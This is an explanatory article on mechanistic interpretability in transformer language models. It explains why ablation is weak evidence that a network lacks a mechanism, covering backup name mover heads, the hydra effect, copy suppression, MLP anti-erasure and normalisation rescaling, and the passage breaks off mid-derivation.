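# Self-repair and backup circuits: why ablation is weak evidence that a neural network lacks a mechanism

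## Ablation and the inference from no effect to no mechanism

Ablation means disabling one part of a trained neural network while it runs and observing what happens to the output. The method is older in neuroscience, where experimenters damage a region of the brain to learn what it did. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, rely heavily on ablation because it is an experiment on the network, not just an observation. If a behaviour collapses when one part is disabled, the behaviour depended on that part.

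Self-repair complicates this inference. In transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models, ablating one part often changes what later parts produce, and this change makes up some of the loss. An important part can therefore seem to matter little. This happens because of how a transformer assembles its output.

### How a transformer scores the next token

A language model receives text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would fit next. A final step converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities. A transformer computes its logits with a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part consists of several attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), consists of thousands of simple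 units called neurons and processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model still used in much of this research, has twelve layers with twelve heads each.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described transformers in a way that later work adopted. At each position in the text, the model carries a vector called the residual stream, which starts as the embedding, the vector that represents the token at that position. Each head and each MLP takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so the final stream is the sum of the embedding and all the components' outputs. The model multiplies the final stream by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get the logits.

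Because the stream is a sum, the score of any one token is a sum too. Write C₁, C₂ and so on for the component outputs at the last position, and w for the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to the token of interest. Then

score = w·C₁ + w·C₂ + … + w·Cₙ + b

where b is a constant for the given input and every other term is one component's own contribution. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, work with this split. It involves one approximation: before the unembedding, a normalisation step divides the whole stream by a number that grows with the stream's size, and the terms add up properly only while that number stays put.

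Each component takes in the whole running sum, including every earlier layer's output. Changing one early output therefore slightly changes the input to every later component.

### Circuits, and the task with Mary and John

*Zoom In* (2020) popularised the word "circuit". In it, Olah and colleagues looked for algorithms in the connections between the neurons of vision networks. In a language model, a circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit, for their purposes, as a sparse part of the network that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. They add that the circuit found depends on the method used to find it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, explain the two usual tests. Removing the circuit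 should reduce performance (necessity), and keeping only the circuit should preserve the behaviour (sufficiency).

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences about two people, such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to ...", where the next word should be "Mary". They call this task indirect object identification. One simple way to solve it is to list the names so far, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

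The measure of performance was the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model scored the right name higher in 99.3% of cases.

The logit difference is useful for ablation work because anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out, leaving only information that distinguishes the names. It is also a narrow measure. The right name received only 49% of the probability on average, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of the same model on the same task, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. A model can rank Mary above John and still put some third word first. An ablation could therefore spoil the completion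 without changing the logit difference, so a finding of no effect applies only to the chosen measure.

Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven groups. The name mover heads, which are nearest the output, attend to "Mary" and copy it into the prediction. Some earlier heads detect the repeated name, and others pass this information on, which steers the name movers' attention away from "John".

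### What goes in the place of a disabled component

Later layers take a vector from every component as input, so disabling a component means replacing its output with something else. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on another, unrelated input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, found that all three are widely used and that there is no consensus on which is best.

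Zero ablation is probably not the cleanest ablation method, because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the usual level of an output as a kind of fixed offset. Wang and colleagues suspected this when zero ablation gave them noisy results. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that the cut-down model had to keep more components to perform well with zero ablation.

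Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the reference set and removes whatever varies, so what it removes depends on the reference set. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences in which three unrelated names replaced the original two. That average keeps the sentence's grammar, including which slots hold names. Averaging over the original sentences would also have kept the information that one name occurs twice, which is half the solution to the task.

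Resample ablation gives the later layers a vector that the component sometimes produces, but the results are noisy because they depend on which unrelated input is used. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, used 15 alternative prompts and still saw substantial variance between them.

The choice of replacement value can change the result by a large factor. Li and Janson argue that a substitution can do harm by deleting information the network needed or by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. To isolate the effect of deletion, they searched for the constant that does the least damage when it replaces a component's output. On the Mary-and-John task, for the median component, this constant did 33.0% of the damage of mean ablation, 17.7% of the damage of resample ablation and 11.1% of the damage of zero ablation. By their reasoning, all the excess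 damage comes from spoofing. Ordinary ablation can therefore overstate a component's importance as well as understate it.

### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right answer through the residual stream alone, with all later components held at their normal values. This is the head's direct effect. If we ablate the head and let the later components recompute their outputs, the score falls by only 0.2, which is the total effect.

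McGrath and colleagues define total and direct effects in the terms of causal inference. The total effect of a variable in the network is the change in the output when that variable is set to a new value and everything downstream responds. The direct effect is the change in the output when the variable is set to the same new value but every other variable keeps its value from the undamaged run. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect.

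In the example, 0.3 of the expected loss has gone missing. Rushing and Nanda call the missing amount self-repair and define it as the change in the score minus the change in the head's direct effect:

self-repair = (−0.2) − (−0.5) = 0.3

The −0.5 is an approximation. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on unrelated text, which on average contributes almost nothing to the right token, so the head loses roughly its whole direct effect. The 0.3 must then come from what happens after the head.

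This figure is repair minus breakage. Some later components may do better without the head while others do worse, so a repair of 0.4 and a breakage of 0.1 give the same 0.3. The figure is negative for a helpful head if ablating it lowers the score by more than the head contributed. Rushing and Nanda treat that case as downstream breakage, not repair.

The definition works well for heads that act on the output directly, such as the name movers, but poorly for heads earlier in a circuit. The heads that detect the repeated "John" contribute almost nothing directly to the score of "Mary"; they influence it through later heads. Their direct effect is close to zero even before ablation. If ablating one of them changes little, there is no direct effect of 0.5 to compare the result with, and so no sign that anything was lost. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that their study covers only the repair of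 direct effects.

### The inference

An ablation gives a null result when it does not detectably change the measured behaviour. When ablating a candidate mechanism gives a null result, a researcher might infer that the network lacks the mechanism, or has it but does not use it.

Automated circuit discovery builds this inference into its code. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that treats the model as a graph of components and connections and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it substitutes the value from a corrupted input, in which the task is not present, and measures how much the output distribution changes. If the change is smaller than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the connection. The pseudocode comment for this step reads "Edge is unimportant, remove permanently".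 On one task, in which GPT-2 small must complete a span of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Earlier manual work had already found all 68, which supports the method. But ACDC also excluded nearly 32,000 connections from the circuit because removing each one had little effect, and it tested most of them after it had already removed others.

Identifying a circuit by hand, such as one of 26 heads, also implies that the heads left out don't matter much for the task. Wang and colleagues tested this explicitly by measuring completeness, which is whether the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task. Their circuit failed the hardest versions of the test.

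Pruning, the removal of parts to make a model smaller or faster, also relies on null results. But it requires only that the model still work on the task without the part, whatever the reason. Problems arise when people use the same result to explain how the intact model does the task.

Ablation can also be used to support claims that a model lacks some knowledge or ability. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, list circuit discovery and the evaluation of unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, among the practices that infer a component's contribution from ablation. An auditor would be making the same kind of inference, with more at stake, if they disabled the components thought to handle planning, got the same text as before and reported that the model does not plan ahead.

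One good experiment can support the claim that a network has a mechanism. If ablating a set of components damages a behaviour, and ablating a random set of the same size and type damages it much less, then the behaviour depends on something in that set. Li and Subramani ran this control across six tasks and five models. The claim must still be modest, because at the level of whole heads and MLPs, the components that mattered were not specific to the task. Ablating the circuit for one task reduced accuracy about as much as ablating the circuit for a different task, with a gap of 0.7 percentage points under one discovery method and 5.4 under another.

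Researchers who claim that a mechanism is absent have to rule out every route by which it could act, for every input within the claim's scope, and report how small an effect they could have missed. Makou and colleagues, for example, tested whether models use different computations to copy common and rare tokens. They extracted 75 circuits from five models and found no reliable evidence of a difference. They reported the smallest advantage their transfer test could detect with 80% power, which was between 0.013 and 0.026 in accuracy depending on the model. They also trained small transformers that did use two different rules and confirmed that their procedure caught the difference. Without this check, a reader could not tell whether the difference was absent or the procedure was unable to detect it. They limited their claim to connections between components, leaving open whether a difference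 exists between token positions or inside a component.

Most ablation nulls come with none of this, and the original study of the Mary-and-John task already gave reason for caution. Wang and colleagues knocked out the twelve MLP layers of GPT-2 small one at a time, and the model did well after each knockout except the first layer's. Inferring no mechanism from no effect would mean concluding that each of the other eleven layers plays no part. But when they knocked out all eleven together, the model could no longer do the task. This shows that the eleven separate results cannot simply be added up. It does not show that these layers have a special role with names, since removing that much of a network might break nearly anything. The same study found a similar problem among the attention heads, some of which start moving names only once the regular name movers are gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation*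 (2026) reports that the eight documented backups of this kind rank near the bottom when researchers ablate heads singly in the intact model.

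## Backup heads and the hydra effect

Wang and colleagues came across backup heads while checking their circuit for the Mary-and-John task. The circuit had several heads of each type, and they worried that they had missed some name movers. To find out, they ablated all the name movers they knew of at once. The model still did the task almost as well as before.

### The name movers

They had found the name movers with path patching, which measures what one head contributes along one route through the network. The experimenters run the model on a normal sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, recording every head's output both times. They then rerun the normal sentence, but on the direct route from the head under study to the logits, they replace the head's output with its output from the unrelated version. Every other head keeps its normal output. If the logit difference falls,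 the head was directly supporting "Mary". The route includes any MLPs after the head, so this measures a slightly broader direct effect than counting the residual stream alone.

Three of the model's 144 heads stood out, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. From the last position in the sentence, these heads place 0.59 of their attention on "Mary" on average. To test whether they copy whatever they attend to, Wang and colleagues took the model's internal representation of a name and computed what each head would write if it attended only to that name. The name was among the five tokens this output favoured most more than 95% of the time for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

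Two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to the names but lower the scores of the names they attend to. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they make the model less confident, which would limit the penalty in training when it is wrong.

### What happened when they were removed

The three name movers are the primary set for this task, the components that carry the behaviour in the undamaged model. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three with their averages, the logit difference fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4.

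They then repeated the path patching on the damaged model. The largest contributors were now heads that had supported the answer only slightly before. Some of these were already in the circuit as heads that steer attention away from "John". Of the rest, Wang and colleagues kept the eight whose effect exceeded 2% and called them backup name movers. They described this choice as arbitrary.

In the undamaged model, four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers. Two others attend about equally to both names and copy both. The last two attend mainly to "John", one to the first mention and one to the second, and copy that name, which is the wrong answer. After the ablation, both negative name movers opposed the right answer less, and head 10.7 began to support it. Some of the 95% that survived therefore came from weaker opposition.

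The order of the layers also limits how well the word "backup" fits these heads. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so a head can respond only to changes in earlier layers. Two of the eight backups, 9.0 and 9.7, are in layer 9. No name mover comes before that layer, so ablating the name movers cannot change what these two heads write. It can change only how much their output counts after the later MLPs and the final normalisation have acted on it. The four backups in layer 10 can respond to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9 but not of 10.0, and only the two in layer 11 can respond to the loss of all three name movers.

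A circuit that omits the backup heads can still closely match the full model as long as no heads are removed. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one that had neither backups nor negative name movers. Before any heads were removed, the simpler circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit came within 0.46. But when they removed heads from both the simpler circuit and the full model, the full model held up much better. The 26-head circuit is probably incomplete too. They searched for the set of heads whose removal would make it differ most from the full model, and found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the normal logit difference.

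### The same heads, measured again in 2026

*Conditional Co-Ablation* measures how the eight backups respond when the three name movers are ablated. On its sentences, the ablation lowered GPT-2 small's logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29. This 11% loss is about twice what Wang and colleagues found, but still small for the three heads that contribute most to the answer. The combined direct contribution of the eight backups rose from +0.57 to +1.68.

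The eight backup heads were already contributing a combined +0.57, or about 0.07 each, before any ablation. When the experimenters ranked the heads of the undamaged model by the effect of ablating each one alone, the ranking picked out the backups only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.603 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The backups' contribution grew gradually as the experimenters removed more of the name movers, while the contribution of randomly chosen heads stayed flat.

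Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each group alone. If the two groups had worked independently, the ratio would have been about 1. Removing either group alone seems to do little damage partly because the other group is still there.

The backups' contribution could rise without being what keeps the model working, so the experimenters tested this by ablating the name movers and freezing the eight backups at their outputs from the undamaged run. Freezing them lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57 ± 0.09 (the match with the +0.57 above is a coincidence), so the backups' response does account for part of the repair. This drop is only about half the 1.11 rise in their direct contribution. The two numbers need not be equal, because later components also react to the backups' output.

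The same test suggests that the eight documented backup heads are not the best set. Freezing a different eight, chosen for how much more each head mattered once the name movers were gone, caused a drop of 0.90 ± 0.07. Freezing eight random heads caused a drop of 0.27 ± 0.37. That spread is wide enough that a random set could sometimes do as much damage as the documented one, so the evidence for the documented set is weaker than the evidence that some set of heads does the repair.

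### Whole layers in a larger model

Wang and colleagues asked whether such compensation would occur beyond their special case. Within a year, McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind saw it in a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters, built to the same design as the lab's Chinchilla models. They had set out to automate ablation studies with an algorithm similar to ACDC, which led them to study how repeated ablation changes the network's computation.

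McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements used to test methods for editing a model's knowledge. Each prompt stops just before the fact, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is baseball. For each prompt, they tracked the logit of the undamaged model's most likely next token, minus the average logit over the whole vocabulary.

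For each attention and MLP layer, they compared the layer's direct contribution to that logit with the drop in the logit after a resample ablation. They expected the drop to be at least as large as the direct contribution, because ablation removes that contribution and may also disrupt later components. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller. The two measures were also poorly correlated, except in the late layers.

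To find out why, they ablated one layer and recomputed the direct contribution of every other layer. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. They conceded that the name is not quite accurate, since sometimes only one layer compensates, and only partly. Many of the later MLP layers had been pushing the answer's score down, a behaviour that McGrath and colleagues call erasure, and after the ablation they pushed it down less.

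McGrath and colleagues called these examples largely anecdotal, and ablated each layer in turn on every prompt. For each ablation, they added up the changes in the direct contributions of all later layers and called the total the compensatory effect. For each layer, they then fitted a straight line between its direct contribution and the compensatory effect of ablating it.

The relation was tightest at layer 23, where the amount the ablated layer had contributed on a prompt explained 92% of the variance in how much the later layers changed. The slope of the line gives the share of the loss that was restored, and it was below one for every layer after layer 13. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the later layers restored about 70% of the loss. An attention layer there that contributed 1 logit directly would therefore seem, under ablation, to be worth about 0.3.

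The relation did not hold in the early or final layers. Ablating an early layer had a large total effect, but early layers contribute almost nothing directly, so there was little direct contribution to restore. Too few layers follow the final ones to compensate much for their ablation.

The 92% figure also doesn't really measure heads taking over from other heads. As McGrath and colleagues ablated deeper layers, the response shifted from attention layers to MLP layers, and at layer 23 almost all of it came from MLPs erasing less. The 70% figure likewise combines both kinds of response, so the hydra effect in the strict sense, where a later attention layer becomes more important, accounts for only part of it.

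McGrath and colleagues' results also warrant caution because they studied one model and one kind of prompt, and they removed whole layers. An attention layer contains many heads, which probably do different jobs, so removing a whole layer is a much larger intervention than removing three heads, as Wang and colleagues did. McGrath and colleagues did not examine individual heads, and they listed as open questions how common the effect is in ordinary text and whether the same heads act as replacements in different contexts.

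McGrath and colleagues point to a precedent for this finding in image classification. Earlier work found that residual networks, which have the same additive structure as transformers, behave like collections of shallower networks, with layers that often do not depend on one another. This predicts that a network will survive the loss of a layer, but not that another layer's contribution will rise in response.

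### The dropout hypothesis

Wang and colleagues had guessed that dropout caused backup heads to form. Dropout sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero at each training step, so that the network cannot come to depend on any one of them. Training this way would favor backup heads, because they help keep the network working when parts are missing.

If the hypothesis is right, a model trained without dropout should not compensate. McGrath and colleagues studied a model trained without dropout or stochastic depth, a related technique that skips whole layers at random. It still restored about 70% of the loss at its middle layers. They concluded that they had disproved the hypothesis.

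That conclusion is right about dropout as a general explanation, since compensation arises without it. Dropout might still make compensation stronger, but testing this would take two models that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout, which McGrath and colleagues did not have. GPT-2 small and the Chinchilla model differ in size, training data and much else, and researchers tested them on different tasks. Dropout might therefore have contributed to the backups in GPT-2 small, although it is no longer needed to explain them.

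Compensation is harder to explain in models trained without dropout. Nobody ablates a model's layers in normal use, so the capacity to survive ablation looks like a waste of parameters. McGrath and colleagues suggested an explanation they call natural dropout, which they stressed was only a conjecture. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters during training, may occasionally break a component. A network that tolerates the failure would then do better in training, even if the tolerance is useless afterwards.

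Rushing and Nanda speculated instead that a model can repair itself without any special protection against damage. On their account, many components can do the same job, and the first one to detect that the job is needed does it and leaves a signal that it is done. If an experimenter removes that component, the signal never appears, and a later component does the job. They also listed evidence against this idea, including circuits such as the one for the Mary-and-John task, in which heads with different roles depend on one another.

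### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024) also addressed the two main limits of the earlier work by ablating single heads instead of whole layers and using ordinary text instead of a single kind of prompt. They took the text from The Pile, a large public dataset. They used a million tokens for GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and the open Pythia models, which were trained on The Pile, and smaller samples for other models such as Llama-7B.

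One study compared each head's direct effect on the correct next token with the change in that token's logit after a resample ablation of the head, for every token in the text. In Pythia-1B, ablating many of the heads lowered the correct token's logit by less than the head's direct effect, averaged over all the text. Some of these heads were in the last layer. Attention and MLP run in parallel in the Pythia models, so no head or MLP comes after a last-layer head, and only the final normalisation step can change in response to the ablation.

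A typical head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so averages over all text obscure much of what it does. Rushing and Nanda therefore also looked, for each head, at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. On those tokens, many heads in the later layers of every model family showed self-repair. This answers one of McGrath and colleagues' open questions by confirming that compensation occurs across the kind of text on which the models were trained, not only in sentences about Mary and John or prompts about facts.

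When the network compensated for an ablated head, a small but noticeable loss remained. The amount of repair differed greatly between heads, even within one layer.

Self-repair also varied greatly from one token to the next. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads, 22.11 and 20.6, looked repaired on average, but on single tokens the repair ranged from almost nothing to more than the ablation removed, in which case the model gave the correct token a higher score without the head than with it. For the other two heads, 23.1 and 20.14, direct effect and ablation effect had no clear relation. Head 20.14 is the more interesting case because its direct effects are large. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the network may repair some heads of this kind almost completely, so ablating them would show almost no effect.

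They had expected cleaner results than McGrath and colleagues got, because they thought removing a whole layer was too drastic, but the results for single heads were just as messy. They concluded that no simple rule, such as 70% repair for every head in the late layers, fits the data. Some of the scatter may be noise from resample ablation, but the variation was large enough that a single percentage for self-repair would be misleading.

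This is compatible with the linear trend that McGrath and colleagues found at layer 23. A layer's output is the sum of many heads, and prompts that all ask for a fact are much more alike than random passages from the internet. Both would reduce variation. The 70% is best read as a figure for the middle layers of one model on one kind of prompt.

Percentages are also hard to use here because they can become very large when a head's direct effect is small. If a head's direct effect on a token is 0.01 and the later change is 0.1, the repair comes to 1,000% of the loss, and a few such tokens can dominate an average. Rushing and Nanda got sensible-looking fractions only by keeping the tokens with the largest direct effects and limiting each fraction to between 0 and 100%, and they warned that both steps affect the answer.

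### Heads without repair, and backups that are not only backups

Some heads may have no backup. Rushing and Nanda remark that induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to be repaired. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the score of the token that followed it, which lets the model continue a repeated phrase. A previous-token head copies information from each token to the next, and induction heads rely on this. Rushing and Nanda suggest that these jobs are so basic that the model always relies on the same heads to do them.

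They call the observation anecdotal and give no figures for it. Their method could easily have missed a repair for previous-token heads, because it measures only direct effects and much of these heads' effect comes through other heads.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* gives some reason to doubt the remark about induction heads. It tested eight models from six architecture families, none of them GPT-2. In each, it searched for induction heads that became more important after a primary set was removed, and added them to an incomplete circuit for the task. In all eight models, these heads completed the circuit better than the same number of random heads did. This suggests that induction has some backup when several heads are missing. The test doesn't measure what share of the loss the network restores, and Rushing and Nanda removed heads one at a time, so both findings could be correct.

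Rushing and Nanda also corrected the original view that name movers and backup name movers are different kinds of head. On a wider range of text, they found cases where the backups move names with the name movers still in place. The backups also began to move names when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. This intervention is equivalent to deleting every component between the two groups, so it removes whatever normally keeps the backups from acting. "Backup" therefore describes what these heads do on one set of sentences in one model rather than a permanent type of head.

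### Larger and newer models

Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium and again found a small set of heads that directly affect the output, though not all of these attend to the two names. The first careful comparison across model sizes came four years later in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026), which used the Mary-and-John task to study why compressing a model sometimes does little harm and sometimes a lot.

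In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, zeroing the ten most important of the heads that retrieve the right name triggered 0.97 logits of repair. The remaining heads and MLPs contributed 0.51, which is the backup response. Heads that normally suppress the answer contributed 0.32 by suppressing it less, and the final normalisation contributed the rest.

Gupta and colleagues then ran the experiment on six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. These models suit the comparison because their developers trained them all on the same data in the same order. Ten heads contribute different amounts in different models, so the researchers compared the models at the point where the ablated heads in each model had been contributing 0.5 logits.

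Ablation removed a direct contribution of about 0.5 logits in both the smallest model (410 million parameters) and the largest (12 billion). The smallest restored about 0.55 logits, so its logit difference ended up slightly higher than before. The largest restored only about 0.12, so its logit difference fell by about 0.38. Ablation alone would therefore make the heads look useless in the smallest model and important in the largest.

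The backup response of the attention heads shrank abruptly as model size increased. Gupta and colleagues measured it at a slightly larger loss of about 0.8 logits, as a share of the loss that remained after the suppressing heads had reduced their suppression. The response offset about 80% of this remaining loss at 410 million parameters and about 9% at 12 billion. It was about as large as the remaining loss in the three smallest models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, and about a tenth of it from 2.8 billion parameters upwards. The larger models still had backup heads, and the selected backup responses protected the output at every size, but the heads offset much less of the loss.

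Gupta and colleagues also damaged heads without removing them, in the smallest Pythia model. They stored the weights of ten retrieval heads at low precision, with deliberately poor settings. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the output fell by only 0.54. Later parts of the network therefore compensate for heads that still run but work badly, as well as for heads that are deleted. When Gupta and colleagues compressed or pruned models of different sizes, they again found less net repair in the larger ones.

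The other evidence doesn't support treating self-repair as mainly a problem for research on small models. The Chinchilla model that restored about 70% of the loss at its middle layers had 7 billion parameters, well within the range where Gupta and colleagues found little repair. The two studies differ in task, model family and whether they removed whole layers or selected heads, and any of these differences could matter. Gupta and colleagues established a trend for only one task, mainly within one family of models.

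Ahmad and colleagues studied four newer instruction-tuned models (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral), each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave the models true and false statements and found one or two neurons per model that accounted for more than half of the verdict. When they weakened the signal in those neurons, 52 of the 81 later units they tested changed in the direction that offset the loss. The offsetting change appeared in all four models, though Ahmad and colleagues dispute that it is a reaction to damage.

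Similar compensation also occurs outside language models. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports it in a vision model that combines attention with a different type of layer. The paper compares each ablation with a disturbance of the same size, in the same place, but unrelated to what the ablated block had computed. The compensation depended on the content of the block, not on the size of the disturbance.

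The largest model in any of these studies has 12 billion parameters. No measurements of self-repair in 2026 frontier models appear to have been published, and outside researchers cannot make them for models whose weights are private, because ablation requires access to a model's internal activations. It is therefore unknown whether the decline in repair that Gupta and colleagues found continues, levels off or reverses in much larger models.

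## How later components make up the loss

A network can restore a lost contribution in several ways, and a total such as 70% does not show which of them produced it. Rushing and Nanda split the total by source. For an ablated head,

self-repair = change in later heads' direct effects + change in later MLP layers' direct effects + effect of the final normalisation

Researchers calculated the changes in the heads and MLPs and attributed the rest to the normalisation step. They had expected later heads and MLPs to do nearly all of the repair, but the normalisation step, which interpretability researchers often treat as a technicality, also did a noticeable amount.

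### A later head does the same job

Components only add to the residual stream, so information that one head uses remains available to every later head. In the Mary-and-John task, the backup heads in layers 10 and 11 can therefore use the same information that steers the name movers' attention away from "John".

Rushing and Nanda speculate that a component signals when a job is done, which would explain why the backup heads normally contribute little. If so, ablating the name movers removes both their push towards "Mary" and this signal, but it leaves the steering information, because that comes from earlier layers. A backup head then receives the steering information without a signal that an earlier head has supplied the name, so it copies "Mary" more strongly.

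*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that one backup head, 10.6, already places 0.29 of its attention on "Mary" from the last position in the undamaged model, but adds only 0.07 to the logit difference. With the three name movers ablated, it adds 0.21. A randomly chosen head's contribution stays near zero. The eight documented backup heads as a group also place 0.19 of their attention on the right name in the undamaged model, compared with 0.03 for other heads.

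When all three name movers are ablated, the backups' combined direct contribution roughly triples, but their outputs grow by only about 15% in size. Most of the increase therefore comes from a change in the direction of their outputs.

The evidence for a "done" signal is weaker. Rushing and Nanda added a head's output to the same head's input and ran the model again. For head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium, the direct effect fell, and it fell further when they added three or five times the output. They called such heads self-repressing. For other heads the direct effect rose, and some showed a mixture of both.

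This experiment shows that some heads do less in response to their own output, but not that the name movers send such a signal to the backup heads. A self-repressing head might instead be responding to how strongly the residual stream already predicts a token, as at least one head in GPT-2 small is known to do.

### Copy suppression

A head that normally lowers the score of the right answer can make up part of the loss from an ablation by lowering that score less. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found this in head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small.

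By layer 10, the stream at the last position favours some next token, such as "Mary". If that token occurs earlier in the text, head 10.7 attends to it and writes a vector that lowers the token's score. The more strongly the stream favours the token, the more strongly the head suppresses it.

Ablating 9.6 and 9.9, the two name movers in layer 9, makes the residual stream entering layer 10 favour "Mary" less. Head 10.7 then attends to "Mary" less and subtracts less from the score for "Mary".

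Head 10.7 suppresses confident copying on ordinary text. An ablation leaves it less to suppress, so the compensation does not require the head to detect damage.

After the ablation, head 10.7 began to support the right answer, probably because the logit difference also includes the score of "John". Without the name movers, the residual stream may favour "John" more than before. If the head then suppresses "John", the difference between the two names grows. Weaker suppression of "Mary" alone could only bring the head's contribution up to zero, not above it.

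Weaker suppression also made up about a third of the repair that Gupta and colleagues measured in GPT-2 XL, though the heads responsible may not all work like head 10.7. Copy suppression acts only on tokens already in the text, so it cannot explain most of the repair that McGrath and colleagues measured on prompts about facts, where the answer, such as "baseball", does not appear in the prompt.

### Erasure by MLP neurons

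On those prompts, much of the repair came from later MLP layers erasing less. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

Suppose an early component P adds x to a token's score. A later component N takes P's output as part of its input and adds −0.7x, so together they add 0.3x. Ablating P also removes N's −0.7x, because N no longer has P's output to cancel. The score therefore falls by only 0.3x, although P's direct effect is x, and the self-repair is the difference, 0.7x. If x is 0.5 logits, the score falls by 0.15 logits and the self-repair is 0.35.

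In this example, the network had been cancelling most of P's contribution, and it stopped when P was ablated. No other component took over P's function. The fall of 0.3x therefore accurately measures how much the score depended on P, while P's direct effect overstates it.

The example works only if N responds to P. If a third, earlier component drove both P and N, and N took no input from P, ablating P would leave N's −0.7x in place and the score would fall by the full x. Rushing and Nanda do not count this case as erasure.

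MLP layers erase earlier outputs through individual neurons. Each neuron computes an activation from the residual stream and multiplies a fixed output vector by it. If the activation rises with a head's output, and the output vector lowers the score of the token that the head raises, the neuron partly cancels the head. Ablating the head lowers the activation, so the neuron subtracts less from that token's score.

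Rushing and Nanda looked for such neurons by ablating head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, which comes just before the final MLP layer. They kept the 2% of tokens on which that layer repaired the most, and picked the neuron that repaired the most on each token. On many of these tokens, the neuron's direct effect was negative before the ablation and less negative afterwards, as anti-erasure predicts. The MLP layer as a whole usually had a strongly positive direct effect on the same tokens, so measuring only the layer's total effect would have hidden the erasure inside it.

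They then ablated one late head in each of four models and measured how much of its direct effect each neuron in the final MLP layer restored. In Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired the most restored at least 10% of the direct effect of head 30.8 in over 40% of cases, a large share for one neuron in a layer of 11,008. In many cases, the top few neurons accounted for most of the layer's total repair.

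These figures make the process look tidier than it is. Rushing and Nanda chose the top neuron for each token by seeing which had changed most, and the largest of 11,008 changes will usually be fairly big. The top neurons' changes can also add up to more than the layer's total repair, because other neurons change in the opposite direction. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the neurons hardly change, while the other 40% change by small amounts that largely cancel out.

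Anti-erasure does not explain all of the MLP repair either. In the three smaller models, most of the top repairing neurons were erasers, but in Llama-7B, on average, only the top one was. The others already supported the correct token before the ablation, so they must have restored the score by supporting it more.

The neurons that repair a head also differ from prompt to prompt. For each token, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that repaired head 10.11 most, and no neuron appeared on more than 16% of the lists. They suggest that different neurons erase different kinds of prediction. Knowing which neurons compensate for a head on one prompt therefore doesn't help much in predicting which ones will do so on another.

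### Rescaling by the final normalisation

The final normalisation can restore part of the score lost to ablation even when no later head or MLP changes its output. It divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. If ablating a head shortens the stream, the model divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains.

Rushing and Nanda derive the size of the effect for a last-layer head in a model of the Pythia kind, where only the normalisation comes after the head. Write r for the final residual stream and w for the vector that turns the stream into one token's score. Leaving out constants, the score in the undamaged model is

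score = w·r / S

The ablation changes the head's output by ΔH and the divisor from S to S′, so the new score is

new score = w·(r + ΔH) / S′ = (S/S′) × (w·r / S) + (S/S′) × (w·ΔH / S)

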